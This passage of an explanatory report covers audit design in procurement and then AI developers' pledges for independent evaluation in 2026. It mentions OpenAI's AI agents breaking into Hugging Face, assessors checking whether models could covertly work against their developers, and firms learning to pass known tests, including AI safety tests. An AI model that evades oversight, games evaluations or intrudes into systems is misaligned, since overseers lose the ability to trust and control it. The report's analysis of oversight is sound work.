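Nathan estimated the law's effects by comparing contracts just above and just below its size threshold, a method called regression discontinuity design. A contract worth $760,000 should be much like one worth $740,000, so if outcomes jump at a threshold of $750,000, the law is the likely cause. Between 2015 and 2020, the threshold was first $750,000 and then $2 million, so Nathan could make the comparison twice, using about 42,000 contracts around the lower threshold and 10,500 around the higher one.

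Below the threshold, an official can approve a price based on his own research, but above it he must either get cost data from the supplier or expect more than one bid.

| Share of contracts | Just below $750,000 | Change above it | Just below $2 million | Change above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official required cost data | 16.3% | +2.8 | 17.6% | +3.9 |
| Only one supplier could bid | 26.5% | −3.9 | 30.2% | −3.9 |
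| More than one supplier bid | 58.5% | +4.4 | 55.5% | +6.3 |
| Price rose after signing | 16.8% | −1.9 | 27.9% | +3.0 (unclear) |
| Cost-plus contract | 22.3% | −1.0 (unclear) | 28.4% | −2.6 |

*Changes are in percentage points, and the "below" columns give averages for the contracts under each threshold. "Unclear" marks estimates that are not statistically distinguishable from zero, even at the 10% level.*

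The rise in competition is the clearest result, because it appears at both thresholds. It also surprised people in the trade, most of whom expected the law to drive bidders away. Nathan attributes the rise to officials wanting to avoid the work that cost data require. By one government estimate, collecting the latest figures from across a supplier's business delays an award by an average of 30 days. Officials can avoid having to collect them by loosening the specifications or looking for another bidder.

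The evidence on contract outcomes is weaker. At the lower threshold, fewer contracts rose in price after signing, and renegotiation was about 3% less frequent. Neither improvement appeared at the higher threshold, where the estimate for price increases has the opposite sign. The fall in cost-plus contracts is statistically detectable only at the higher threshold, and the evidence there is marginal.

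These results are weak evidence about the effect of the threat of an audit. The law increased the use of cost data in only three or four contracts out of a hundred, and suppliers faced more rival bidders only on contracts for which officials did not require the data. The decline in price increases at the lower threshold also held for those contracts, which Nathan takes as a sign that the extra competition was genuine. A separate set of cost accounting rules had the same threshold during these years, so the estimates combine the effects of the law and those rules.

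Nathan did not study bid prices, and the number of later price increases is a poor substitute for them. A contractor who builds a generous margin into the first price has less need to ask for more money later, so the contract would look well run in these data even if the government had overpaid from the start.

Some suppliers might have kept their prices just under the threshold to avoid the law. Nathan found at most 172 more contracts than expected just below $2 million, or 1.6% of that sample. His main results did not change when he left out contracts close to the threshold. He also found no jump in bidding at either amount when it was not the legal threshold, so the law probably caused the increase in bidding.

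The law may therefore save money mainly by making it inconvenient for officials to deal with a single supplier. This depends on how scrutiny affects officials' workload, since audits in Chile led officials to use auctions less. Raising the US defence threshold to $10 million removes that inconvenience for many mid-sized contracts. Researchers could also use the change to repeat Nathan's comparison with prices included, because contracts signed before July 2026 keep the old threshold.

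### Better records and reluctant bidders

Scrutiny can change a supplier's records even if it doesn't change the bid. Before awarding a contract, US officials may check whether the supplier's accounting system can separate costs by job and whether its timekeeping is accurate. For some contracts, government auditors later examine bills and payroll records, and they can be much more thorough than the auditors of a company's annual accounts. If they find the supplier's systems inadequate, the government can withhold payment.

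In *Government procurement and changes in firm transparency*, Samuels (2018) asked whether this pressure also improves what companies tell investors. She studied US government contracts worth over $7 trillion, awarded between 2000 and 2016. Companies with larger contracts published more forecasts and announced their earnings sooner. Their share prices also went unchanged on fewer days, which Samuels treats as a sign that investors had better information. Companies improved on these measures when they began working for the government, compared with similar companies that didn't.

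Winning a large contract could also improve a company's reporting in other ways, such as by making its revenue easier to forecast. But Samuels found that the link was stronger for contracts with closer monitoring, such as those that required cost data or reimbursed the supplier's costs. She also looked at 1970, when Congress created a board to set uniform cost accounting rules for defence contractors. Trading in the shares of leading military contractors then improved by her measure, compared with other companies in the same industries. The contractors already worked for the government, so new contracts are a less likely explanation for the improvement.

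For a buyer, better records should raise the detection rate d. A contractor who logs his hours separately for each job will find it harder to bill the landlord for a day he spent elsewhere. But Samuels measured what investors could learn, and a company can publish good forecasts while overcharging the government. She also notes that the government had a large backlog of contractor audits, so some suppliers may have kept careful records for audits that took place years later.

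Suppliers may also worry that competitors will see their records. Under US freedom of information law, a competitor can ask the government for documents that a contractor has submitted. *Proprietary Information Cost of Contracting with the Government* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that firms became more willing to bid for government work after the Supreme Court gave contractors better protection against such requests. This worry is unrelated to lying, since even an honest contractor may not want his rivals to learn how he does the job for $60. A buyer that wants to audit costs without losing bidders should therefore keep what it learns confidential.

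### Honesty without audits

In a laboratory, the researcher can set each supplier's cost and see how much the supplier overstates it. Several experiments on company budgets have done this without audits, which gives a baseline for how much lying audits could deter. A participant plays a manager who knows what production will cost and asks headquarters for the money. Headquarters approves any request within the possible range and never learns the true cost, and the manager keeps any money left over.

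A manager who cares only about money would always ask for the maximum. In 2001 Evans and colleagues found that managers often asked for less, which suggests that they also valued honesty. In the gutter example, some contractors with a cost of $60 would then claim $80, even though nobody would question $100. If all of them did so, an audit programme that prevented every lie would save the landlord only half as much as the standard theory predicts.

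A contractor's honesty may also depend on who else gains from a lie. In *Shared interest and honesty in budget reporting*, Church, Hannan and Kuang (2012) gave each manager an assistant who had no say in the budget. In some groups, the two shared any money budgeted beyond what was needed. Managers reported less honestly when they shared this money, whether or not the assistant knew about the exaggeration. Church and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that a lie is easier to justify when it also helps someone else. In a second experiment, managers were more honest when they knew that the assistant preferred a truthful report.

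A supplier is usually a company, and inflated bills can pay for its employees' bonuses as well as its owner's profit. So the tendency to lie less than one could may be weaker among real suppliers than among participants who keep all the money themselves. Headquarters was also imaginary in the experiments by Church and colleagues, so lying didn't take money from another participant. People might be more hesitant to lie if it did.

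### Bargaining and bidding in the laboratory

The experiment in *Understanding contract audits* is closer to procurement, because buyers and sellers negotiated and the buyer could order an audit. The lower prices and more frequent agreements described earlier are encouraging, but they need not come from deterrence, because an audit that reveals the seller's costs also helps the buyer bargain. If the landlord learns that the contractor's cost is $60, he can offer $70 even if the contractor faces no penalty for having asked for $100.

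Buyers in that experiment ordered audits more often than standard economic reasoning can explain. Psychological theory, which includes attitudes and social expectations as well as money, explained their choices well. A buyer who likes auditing may pay more for an audit than it saves, which is the reverse of the earlier commitment problem.

*Procurement under Imperfect Verification* (Requate, Stenzel and Waichman, 2026) is a newer experiment that tests whom to audit when suppliers compete for work. The researchers registered the design in June 2026 and planned to finish by mid-September. Groups of five suppliers and one buyer play fifteen rounds. Each supplier chooses how much costly effort to make and then reports an effort level to the buyer, who can't see the true one. A computer audits one supplier and shows the buyer the result, and the buyer then hires three of the five. The design could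 apply to buyers who ask suppliers for the carbon footprint of their products.

The experiment compares three audit rules. The computer either picks a supplier at random, is more likely to pick suppliers with higher reports, or always audits the highest report. If everyone cares only about money, the theory predicts that the choice of rule will make no difference. All suppliers should report the maximum effort of 50, because a lower report could lose them the contract. When all five reports are identical, every rule amounts to a random audit. This differs from the landlord's audit of the higher of two cost claims, where a contractor could avoid the audit by claiming less and still get paid.

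The theory also predicts that true effort will be no higher than 17. A supplier has a one in five chance of an audit, and at worst the buyer rejects him in that round. The suppliers' labels change between rounds, so the buyer can't punish him later. Beyond 17, a supplier saves more by making no effort than he expects to lose from a possible audit.

People may well behave differently. If some suppliers report honestly, as the budget experiments suggest, the reports will differ and the targeted rules can use those differences. The planned sample of 450 participants should be large enough to detect a difference of about ten points in effort between rules, but could easily miss one of three or four.

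Every group in this experiment faces one audit per round, so the results can show which rule works best but not how suppliers behave without the threat of an audit. The registered design also has no price bids, so it can't show whether suppliers would charge more to cover the risk. The audit always reveals a supplier's true effort, which most real auditors can't do.

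## How can an audit take place and still fail?

A buyer can carry out every audit it announced and still get little honesty in return. Officials may switch to purchases that auditors check less closely, and suppliers may hide the evidence or increase their actual spending to match an inflated bill. An auditor who depends on the supplier for work may not report what he finds.

### Avoiding the longest checklist

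*Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2023) found that audits discouraged Chilean public bodies from buying through auctions. The government wanted more auctions, and senior staff at the comptroller, the national audit agency, had assumed that audits would encourage them. Public bodies in Chile spend most of their procurement money through auctions, in which any qualified firm can bid. They can also sign a direct contract with a supplier of their choice, usually after getting a single quote.

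In 2011 and 2012 the comptroller gave each public body a score based mainly on its size. Among medium-risk bodies, those just above certain cutoffs were 16–19 percentage points more likely to get an audit than those just below. As in Nathan's study of US contracts near a legal threshold, the two groups should otherwise be alike, because the bodies didn't know the score existed and couldn't choose which side of a cutoff they fell on.

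Bodies just above a cutoff spent 7–9 percentage points less of their budget through auctions and 6–8 points more through direct contracts. Crossing the cutoff raised the chance of an audit by less than 20 percentage points, so the effect of an actual audit must be several times larger. Simple scaling implies that an audit cut the auction share by 38–49 points, but Gerardino and colleagues warn that this estimate is unreliable.

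Officials claimed an emergency for more than half of the extra direct contracting. This excuse is hard to disprove, because a buyer can make almost any purchase urgent by delaying it.

The change affected who won contracts. The share of a public body's purchases won by suppliers new to it fell by 2–5 percentage points, from about 17%. Large firms' share fell by 5–7 points, from about 30%. Outside the capital region, the share won by firms from elsewhere in the country fell by 3–7 points, from about 45%. Prices rose by 10–15% for products that officials shifted most strongly towards direct contracts. However, Gerardino and colleagues could compare prices only for goods sold in clear units such as litres or kilograms, which made up about 2% of spending.

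To find out why officials avoided auctions, the comptroller ran extra audits of 105 contracts in 2015 and recorded every check. Auditors made an average of 51 checks per auction and 19 per direct contract. They found about 4.5 infractions per auction and 1.8 per direct contract, and were twice as likely to recommend a formal investigation of an auction. The differences barely changed after the researchers adjusted for the product and the size of the purchase.

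Auditors found roughly nine infractions per hundred checks under both procedures, so officials who ran auctions don't seem to have been more careless. Auctions gave the auditors more steps to check. Suppose the landlord reprimands his agent for every missing form. If inviting bids takes ten forms and calling the usual contractor takes three, the agent has a good reason to call the usual contractor.

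The penalty for an infraction was mostly informal. In a survey of 213 procurement officers, fewer than one in five thought dismissal, demotion or criminal punishment was very likely. But many expected reprimands and damage to their careers, and 73% rated the overall consequences as at least as bad as losing 5% of their income for a year.

At the start of the year, the comptroller notified the public bodies it had selected for audit and told them which documents to prepare. The audits usually covered contracts from the previous three years, so the notice came too late to change those. But officials learned from the audits that auctions attract more checks, and they took this into account in new purchases. Keeping the next target secret wouldn't remove the incentive to avoid auctions, because officials also hear about audits from colleagues at other public bodies.

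Gerardino and colleagues suggest checking the same number of steps in each procedure, examining claims of emergency more closely, or auditing direct contracts more often, but they did not test these remedies. The US cost data law is encouraging, though, because it required the extra paperwork for purchases from a single supplier, and officials responded by finding more bidders.

### Passing the test without changing the conduct

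Firms that rig bids agree in advance who will win and at what price. An auditor can look for traces of the agreement in the bids, but the firms can remove those traces once they know what the auditor is looking for.

Japan's land ministry awards about 9,000 construction contracts a year. It divides each bid's quality score by its price, and the highest ratio wins if the price is below a secret maximum. Suppose a group of colluding firms wants a member with a quality score of 120 to win at a price of 100, a ratio of 1.2. Another member with a quality score of 150 would win at any price below 125, so it bids 126 and narrowly loses.

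When firms compete, chance largely decides who narrowly wins and who narrowly loses, so the two groups should bid the same price on average. If narrow losers keep bidding much higher than narrow winners, the firms are probably colluding. In *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*, Kawai and Nakabayashi (2024) applied this test and a related one to more than 4,000 firms and identified 240 with suspicious bids.

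In February 2019 the researchers wrote to 107 of these firms, chosen at random in groups that often bid together. The letter explained the tests, listed the auctions they had examined, and compared the firm's bids with those of Nippo, a paving company that the competition authority had prosecuted for bid-rigging. The other 133 firms received no letter.

Before the letters went out, narrow losers in both groups bid about 2% more than the winner. Afterwards, the gap shrank to 0.3% among firms that had received a letter and to 1.4% among the others. If the letters had no effect, randomly choosing who received them would produce a difference this large between the two groups' declines less than 5% of the time. The second test found a difference in the same direction, but chance could easily explain it.

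Winning bids stayed at about 95% of the ministry's maximum price, whereas prices usually drop sharply when collusion ends. Losing firms also bid above the maximum more often, which guaranteed that they would lose. The ministry gives such bids the lowest quality score or none at all, so they no longer look like narrow losses. Kawai and Nakabayashi conclude that the firms continued to collude and had found a way to pass the first test without lowering the winner's price. An auditor using only that test might have concluded that the firms had started to compete.

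This is an inference from the bids, since the researchers couldn't observe the agreements. The letters also came from academics and threatened no investigation, so the firms' responses show how they react to learning about a test rather than to a likely punishment. Nippo's own bids looked competitive after the authority investigated paving firms. Kawai and Nakabayashi also cite studies in which share dealers and banks stopped suspected manipulation soon after newspapers reported it.

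The letters revealed both the test and the bids that had failed it, which lowered the test's detection rate for the firms that received them. In an earlier draft, Kawai and Nakabayashi (2023) advised regulators to be cautious about sharing such details when firms can easily hide the evidence. A regulator could instead announce that it screens all bids, without saying how. The same problem affects any test that people can study in advance, including safety tests of AI systems.

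Using several tests at once also helps. Bidding too high to win is a well-known sign of collusion, so the firms that escaped the first test became easier to detect with a test for such bids.

### Spending that is real but unnecessary

Suppose a landlord has agreed to reimburse whatever a contractor spends on a job, up to $100. If the contractor pads a $60 job by hiring his cousin for $40, he has real receipts for $100, so he passes a cost audit.

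*Cost Padding in Regulated Monopolies* (Bougheas and Worrall, 2001) models a firm like this. The regulator can see only the firm's total cost, which is the true cost of the work plus the padding. The firm benefits from the padding, but by less than the padding costs, and each additional dollar is worth less to it than the one before. Suppose the first dollar paid to the cousin is worth 80 cents to the contractor, and the value of each further dollar falls steadily to zero at $40. The full $40 is then worth $16 to him.

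Cost-plus contracts encourage suppliers to pad their costs with any spending that benefits them even slightly, because the buyer pays for it. If profit is a percentage of cost, suppliers gain even from spending that is otherwise worthless to them. With a 10% margin and no upper limit on payment, a supplier that wastes $40 would earn another $4.

A fixed price removes this temptation, because the contractor keeps every dollar he doesn't spend. But the landlord doesn't know whether the job will cost the contractor $60 or $100. He can offer a choice between a fixed price of $76 and reimbursement of $100 in recorded costs. The low-cost contractor gains $16 either way, so an extra dollar would persuade him to take the fixed price. The high-cost contractor takes the reimbursement. If the two types are equally common, the landlord pays $88 on average instead of $100.

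The landlord can do better by allowing some padding. Suppose he changes the second option so that the contractor must show costs of $115 but receives only $105.25. A high-cost contractor can spend the extra $15 on things that are worth $9.75 to him, so he still breaks even. For a low-cost contractor, this option is now worth only $6.25, because padding is worth at most $16 to him and he would have to cover $9.75 of the recorded costs himself. The landlord can therefore cut the fixed price to $66.25, and his average payment falls to $85.75.

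Bougheas and Worrall find more generally that the best contract allows some padding, and that high-cost firms pad more than low-cost ones. An auditor who finds padding therefore hasn't necessarily found a breach of contract, since the regulator may have allowed for it. If the regulator can pay to learn how much of the cost is padding, it audits high-cost firms, and only low-cost firms pad.

Evidence on the scale of padding is poor because firms conceal it and published cases often mix it with plain fraud. Bougheas and Worrall cite a 1984 audit by the US Defense Department's inspector general, which found inflated charges for spare parts and tools in over a third of cases, with the excess equal to about 6% of the equipment's value. They also mention a hammer that sold for $7 in shops but cost the Pentagon $436. A large part of that price was overhead and labour that the Pentagon's own accounting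 rules allowed, so auditors applying those rules would have approved it.

Early notice makes padding easier. A contractor who learns before starting a job that an auditor will check his receipts can collect real ones by spending more, while one who learns after the job is done can only forge them. Keeping secret which jobs will be audited doesn't help much, because real receipts would pass an audit of any job.

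A more useful warning is that the auditor will compare the hours and materials with those of similar jobs. The running-score scheme described earlier makes a similar comparison, between each bill and the contractor's known average cost. But such comparisons risk more false alarms than checking receipts does, because a contractor may have had a good reason to spend more than usual, such as rotten boards behind the gutter.

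### When the supplier pays the auditor

If a contractor hires the inspector who checks his work, the inspector has a reason to keep the contractor happy. Suppose the inspector earns $10 after expenses on each job and values a dollar from the next job at 90 cents. By the earlier formula, he values his future work for the contractor at $90, and he could lose all of it by reporting that one of the contractor's claims is false.

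Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true level was usually higher. According to GlobalDev, a blog on development research, about 29% of the reports under this system falsely showed that the plant complied.

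The researchers and the state's pollution regulator tested a different system on 233 of 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned an auditor to each plant and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians rechecked a random sample of the readings. Auditors earned a bonus for accuracy in the second year, according to 3ie, an organisation that supported the study.

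Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance, which would bring the rate down from 29% to about 6%. They reported pollution readings 50–70% higher than auditors under the old system did. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the plants then cut their emissions by 28%.

This experiment is the best evidence that an audit system can fail because of the auditor's incentives, since it measured both the honesty of the reports and the plants' response. Auditors could work under both systems, so the new one probably didn't just attract more honest people. But the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and rechecking together, so the overall comparison can't show which mattered most. 3ie reports that the regulator later approved changes to its audit scheme. AI developers that choose and pay their own assessors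 create a similar conflict of interest.

Under the new system, technicians rechecked some of the auditors' readings. The auditors couldn't know in advance which ones, so falsifying any of them was risky. Advance notice can't explain the difference between the two systems, because plants under both knew that an auditor would come.

The United States also lets organisations that receive federal grants choose the auditors who check how they spend the money. An organisation must hire a private auditor if it spends more than a set amount of grant money in a year. A reform that took effect in 2015 raised this threshold from $500,000 to $750,000, which exempted about 10% of the organisations. *Contagious Deregulation* (Hajda, Kalmenovitz and Xu, 2024) studies what happened to the organisations that still needed an audit.

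One study compared auditors who had at least one client below the new threshold with auditors whose clients were all above it. After the reform, the first group's rate of negative opinions about their remaining clients fell by 3 percentage points relative to the second group, or about 41% of its earlier level. Adverse opinions, which auditors reserve for the most serious problems, fell by 84%.

The likely reason is that auditors who had lost clients became more afraid of losing others. After a negative opinion, a client was about 11% more likely to change auditors and about 17% more likely to stop receiving large grants, and in either case the auditor lost the client.

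Auditor leniency seems a more likely explanation than better behaviour among the remaining clients, although Hajda and colleagues couldn't observe misconduct directly. Their comparison adjusts for lasting differences between clients, and the results were similar when they looked only at organisations with large grants both before and after the reform. For better behaviour to explain the results, it would have to be concentrated among clients whose auditors had lost business.

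Once the threshold was raised, thousands of small organisations knew that nobody would audit them. The change also weakened the audits of larger ones. Hajda and colleagues suggest subsidising auditors' costs or having the government do the audits itself. They tested these ideas only in a model, in which removing the cost of issuing a negative opinion raises the estimated share of such opinions from 8% to 19%. The experiment in Gujarat suggests that assigning auditors at random and paying them centrally might also help.

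### Announcing the rule but not the target

A buyer with few auditors has to decide how much to reveal about whom it will audit. Suppose the landlord hires 100 contractors, half with a cost of $60 and half with a cost of $100. The penalty is $60, so auditing two in five of the contractors who claim a cost of $100 is just enough to deter lying, but he has enough auditors for only ten audits.

| What the landlord announces | Contractors who lie | Overcharges after repayments |
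|---|---|---|
| Ten audits, drawn from the high claims of all 100 contractors | 50 | $1,800 |
| An audit of every high claim from 20 named contractors | 40 | $1,600 |
| An audit of two in five high claims from 50 named contractors | 25 | $1,000 |

*The named groups have the same mix of costs as the whole, and contractors who are indifferent tell the truth.*

If the landlord spreads ten audits over all the contractors, the threat is too weak to deter any of them. Naming the exact targets deters them but wastes audits, because a lower chance of an audit would also deter them. He does best by naming a group, announcing its audit rate and keeping the individual targets secret. The Brazilian audit agency did much the same when it told 120 mayors that it would audit 30 of their municipalities. As with any fixed audit budget, the landlord's plan works only if the contractors in the group expect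 each other to be honest.

The best size for the group depends on the penalty. If the penalty rises to $160, auditing one high claim in five is enough, so the landlord can cover all 100 contractors without naming any. If there is no penalty, contractors are deterred from lying only if an audit is certain, so his best option is to name 20 of them. As in Lazear's example of police and speeding drivers, hiding the target is better when the penalty is large enough for a partial risk to deter people.

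The landlord should collect receipts with each claim, before he draws the contractors to audit and notifies them, so that there is less time for forgery. He should also say in advance what counts as a false claim, so that honest contractors don't make one by accident, but he doesn't have to reveal which comparisons the auditor will use to detect false claims.

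## What have AI developers pledged, and what happens if they break the pledge?

In the examples so far, the buyer announced the audit, but in AI most announcements have come from the developers, who are the suppliers. This is like the gutter contractor inviting an inspector to check his invoices, but choosing the inspector himself and deciding which invoices to show. The invitation can still be informative, because a contractor with false invoices has more to fear from an inspector than an honest one. But that is true only if the inspector has a good chance of finding a false invoice and the contractor loses something if one is found.

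### The White House accord

The broadest pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump and executives from six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* lists the executives as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sundar Pichai of Google.

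The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord, which sets out four "layers of controls and audits". Each company runs internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially around cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an "independent external auditor or evaluator" does the same. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

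The external auditor assesses only whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", not whether the company tells the public the truth. Similarly, a contractor can follow his own bookkeeping rules and still charge $100 for a $60 job if the rules allow it.

The National Law Review points out that the accord also sets no auditor qualifications, independence standards, testing methods or reporting requirements, and doesn't require companies to publish the results. It contains no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance, although Trump called it "morally binding". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. She runs a firm that sells such assessments, so she would gain from stricter standards, but the accord does allow such differences.

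Officials met the companies on 3 December and set some dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form their internal teams, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance. None of these dates is a deadline for completing an audit, and a company may hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor is supposed to check.

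### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI have each promised more than the accord requires. On 12 September, Amodei called on AI companies to give outside teams "employee-like access" to verify whether companies keep their safety commitments (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Anthropic committed to these "embedded evaluators", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same.

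Anthropic has gone further in carrying this out. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had started work. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may criticise these redactions in public without revealing the redacted information.

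Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. The company is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One is SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing one chapter of a risk report Anthropic published in August. So a group described as an "independent evaluator" at Anthropic could still need the company's approval to publish, depending on its tier.

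Evaluators' right to publish was in dispute until shortly before the October announcement. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that it reserved approval rights for reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

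OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them.
- METR will assess alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward.
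- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and publish what it discovers.

OpenAI says assessors will get some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and saved versions of models. This access is substantial, but less than an employee has. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and can choose which staff Apollo speaks to. OpenAI also acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but these details come from the announcements.

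NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, OpenAI must be brought in before they have a substantive conversation. This rule could matter more than any missing document, because an employee who knows that a safety claim is false may well keep quiet if the employer has to hear about the conversation first. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

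Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, concludes that the programme plausibly meets OpenAI's commitment under the accord but falls short of Altman's pledge. That seems right. The accord commitment is much harder to break because it requires only an independent auditor or evaluator and doesn't define either, whereas Altman promised a specific level of access.

### What an evaluator can find

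The best evidence on whether deep access helps comes from two reviews that METR published on 5 November. The work began before Amodei's pledge, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described it as separate from the embedded programme in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But METR compared a company's public claims with its private evidence, as an embedded evaluator is supposed to do.

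In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

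In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's overall verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

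This was probably not a misreport in the sense used here, because the public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate. But the company left out its doubts. Only someone who had read both versions could have noticed, so a reviewer limited to the published report would almost never catch such an omission.

The public still can't check most of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and describe the evidence it had to leave out. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would increase the very risks METR was worried about. That argument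 is reasonable, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement.

Access is also of limited use if there are too few evaluators. Anthropic has compared its evaluators to bank examiners. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, while six people at an AI company would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

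An earlier investigation supports him. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers then investigated at OpenAI for a total of six days. Mother Jones reports that the researchers had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

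### Who pays the assessor

Readers have to trust the evaluators, so it matters who pays them. In September, Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It also concedes that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic would pay Accenture, though the company said pooled or government funding would be better. The experiment on factory pollution in Gujarat gives good reason to agree, because auditors there became far more honest when they were paid centrally, assigned at random and rechecked.

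An evaluator can depend on a developer without being paid by it. METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments and relies on donations. In August it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, so it doesn't need developers' fees to survive. But developers give it access to their models and free tokens, the units in which they meter use. An evaluator that upsets a developer could lose the access it needs for its next report, much as an inspector who upsets a contractor could lose his next job.

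Desai raises a different conflict, in which a firm assesses controls it helped design. Goodfire's work at OpenAI comes close to this. Mother Jones reports that Goodfire will use its own software to debug OpenAI's models and improve their alignment. If Goodfire later reported that the models were well aligned, it would partly be assessing its own work.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that AI companies pay into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit. The fund, rather than the developers, would select and pay the assessors. They estimate that if each company contributed 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a top company would pay $10–50 million, similar to what large listed companies pay their financial auditors. Assessors would also have to move on from a company after a set period. The proposal still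 depends on companies agreeing to pay and to give access to the assessors the fund selects.

| Pledge | Is an audit certain? | What the evaluator can see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Companies promise to hire an auditor, with no date for a finished audit | Undefined | Undefined |
| METR at Anthropic | Yes, already under way | About as much as internal risk staff, with some exclusions | METR, subject to narrow redactions |
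| SecureBio at Anthropic | Yes, but only of one chapter | Material for a narrow investigation | Anthropic, which must approve the report |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Yes, for four months | Selected models, data and staff | Apollo, subject to redactions |

*The main pledges as of early December 2026. None appears to include a penalty for a developer that makes a false claim.*

All of these arrangements are voluntary, so a developer could also end one that had become uncomfortable. This is the commitment problem again, except that the party tempted to cancel the audit is now the one being audited.

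### If being caught costs nothing

Suppose a developer falsely claims that a new model has passed a safety test. This lets it release the model two months early and earn an extra $100 million. Half a year later, an evaluator shows that the claim was false. The contractor in the gutter example had to hand back his $40 when an audit exposed him, but nobody makes the developer hand back the $100 million.

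Since the developer keeps the gain G whether or not the evaluator catches it, honesty pays only if:

p × d × F ≥ G

If an audit is certain (p = 1) and exposes half of all false claims (d = 0.5), the penalty must be at least $200 million to deter lying. If the audit exposes one in five, the penalty must be at least $500 million. Without a penalty, lying is profitable even if evaluators check every claim and catch every false one. A promise to let evaluators in can therefore raise p to 1 without deterring any false claims.

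An evaluator's report can partly make up for a missing penalty if it comes before the release. The developer then loses the $100 million it hoped to gain, but only if the board or the customers respond by insisting on a delay. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Her examples include a duty to fix the problems that testers find and a way to tell outsiders about failed safety checks. The accord calls for a board committee to make sure that the company fixes problems, but doesn't specify what the committee must do if the company refuses.

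### Where a penalty could come from

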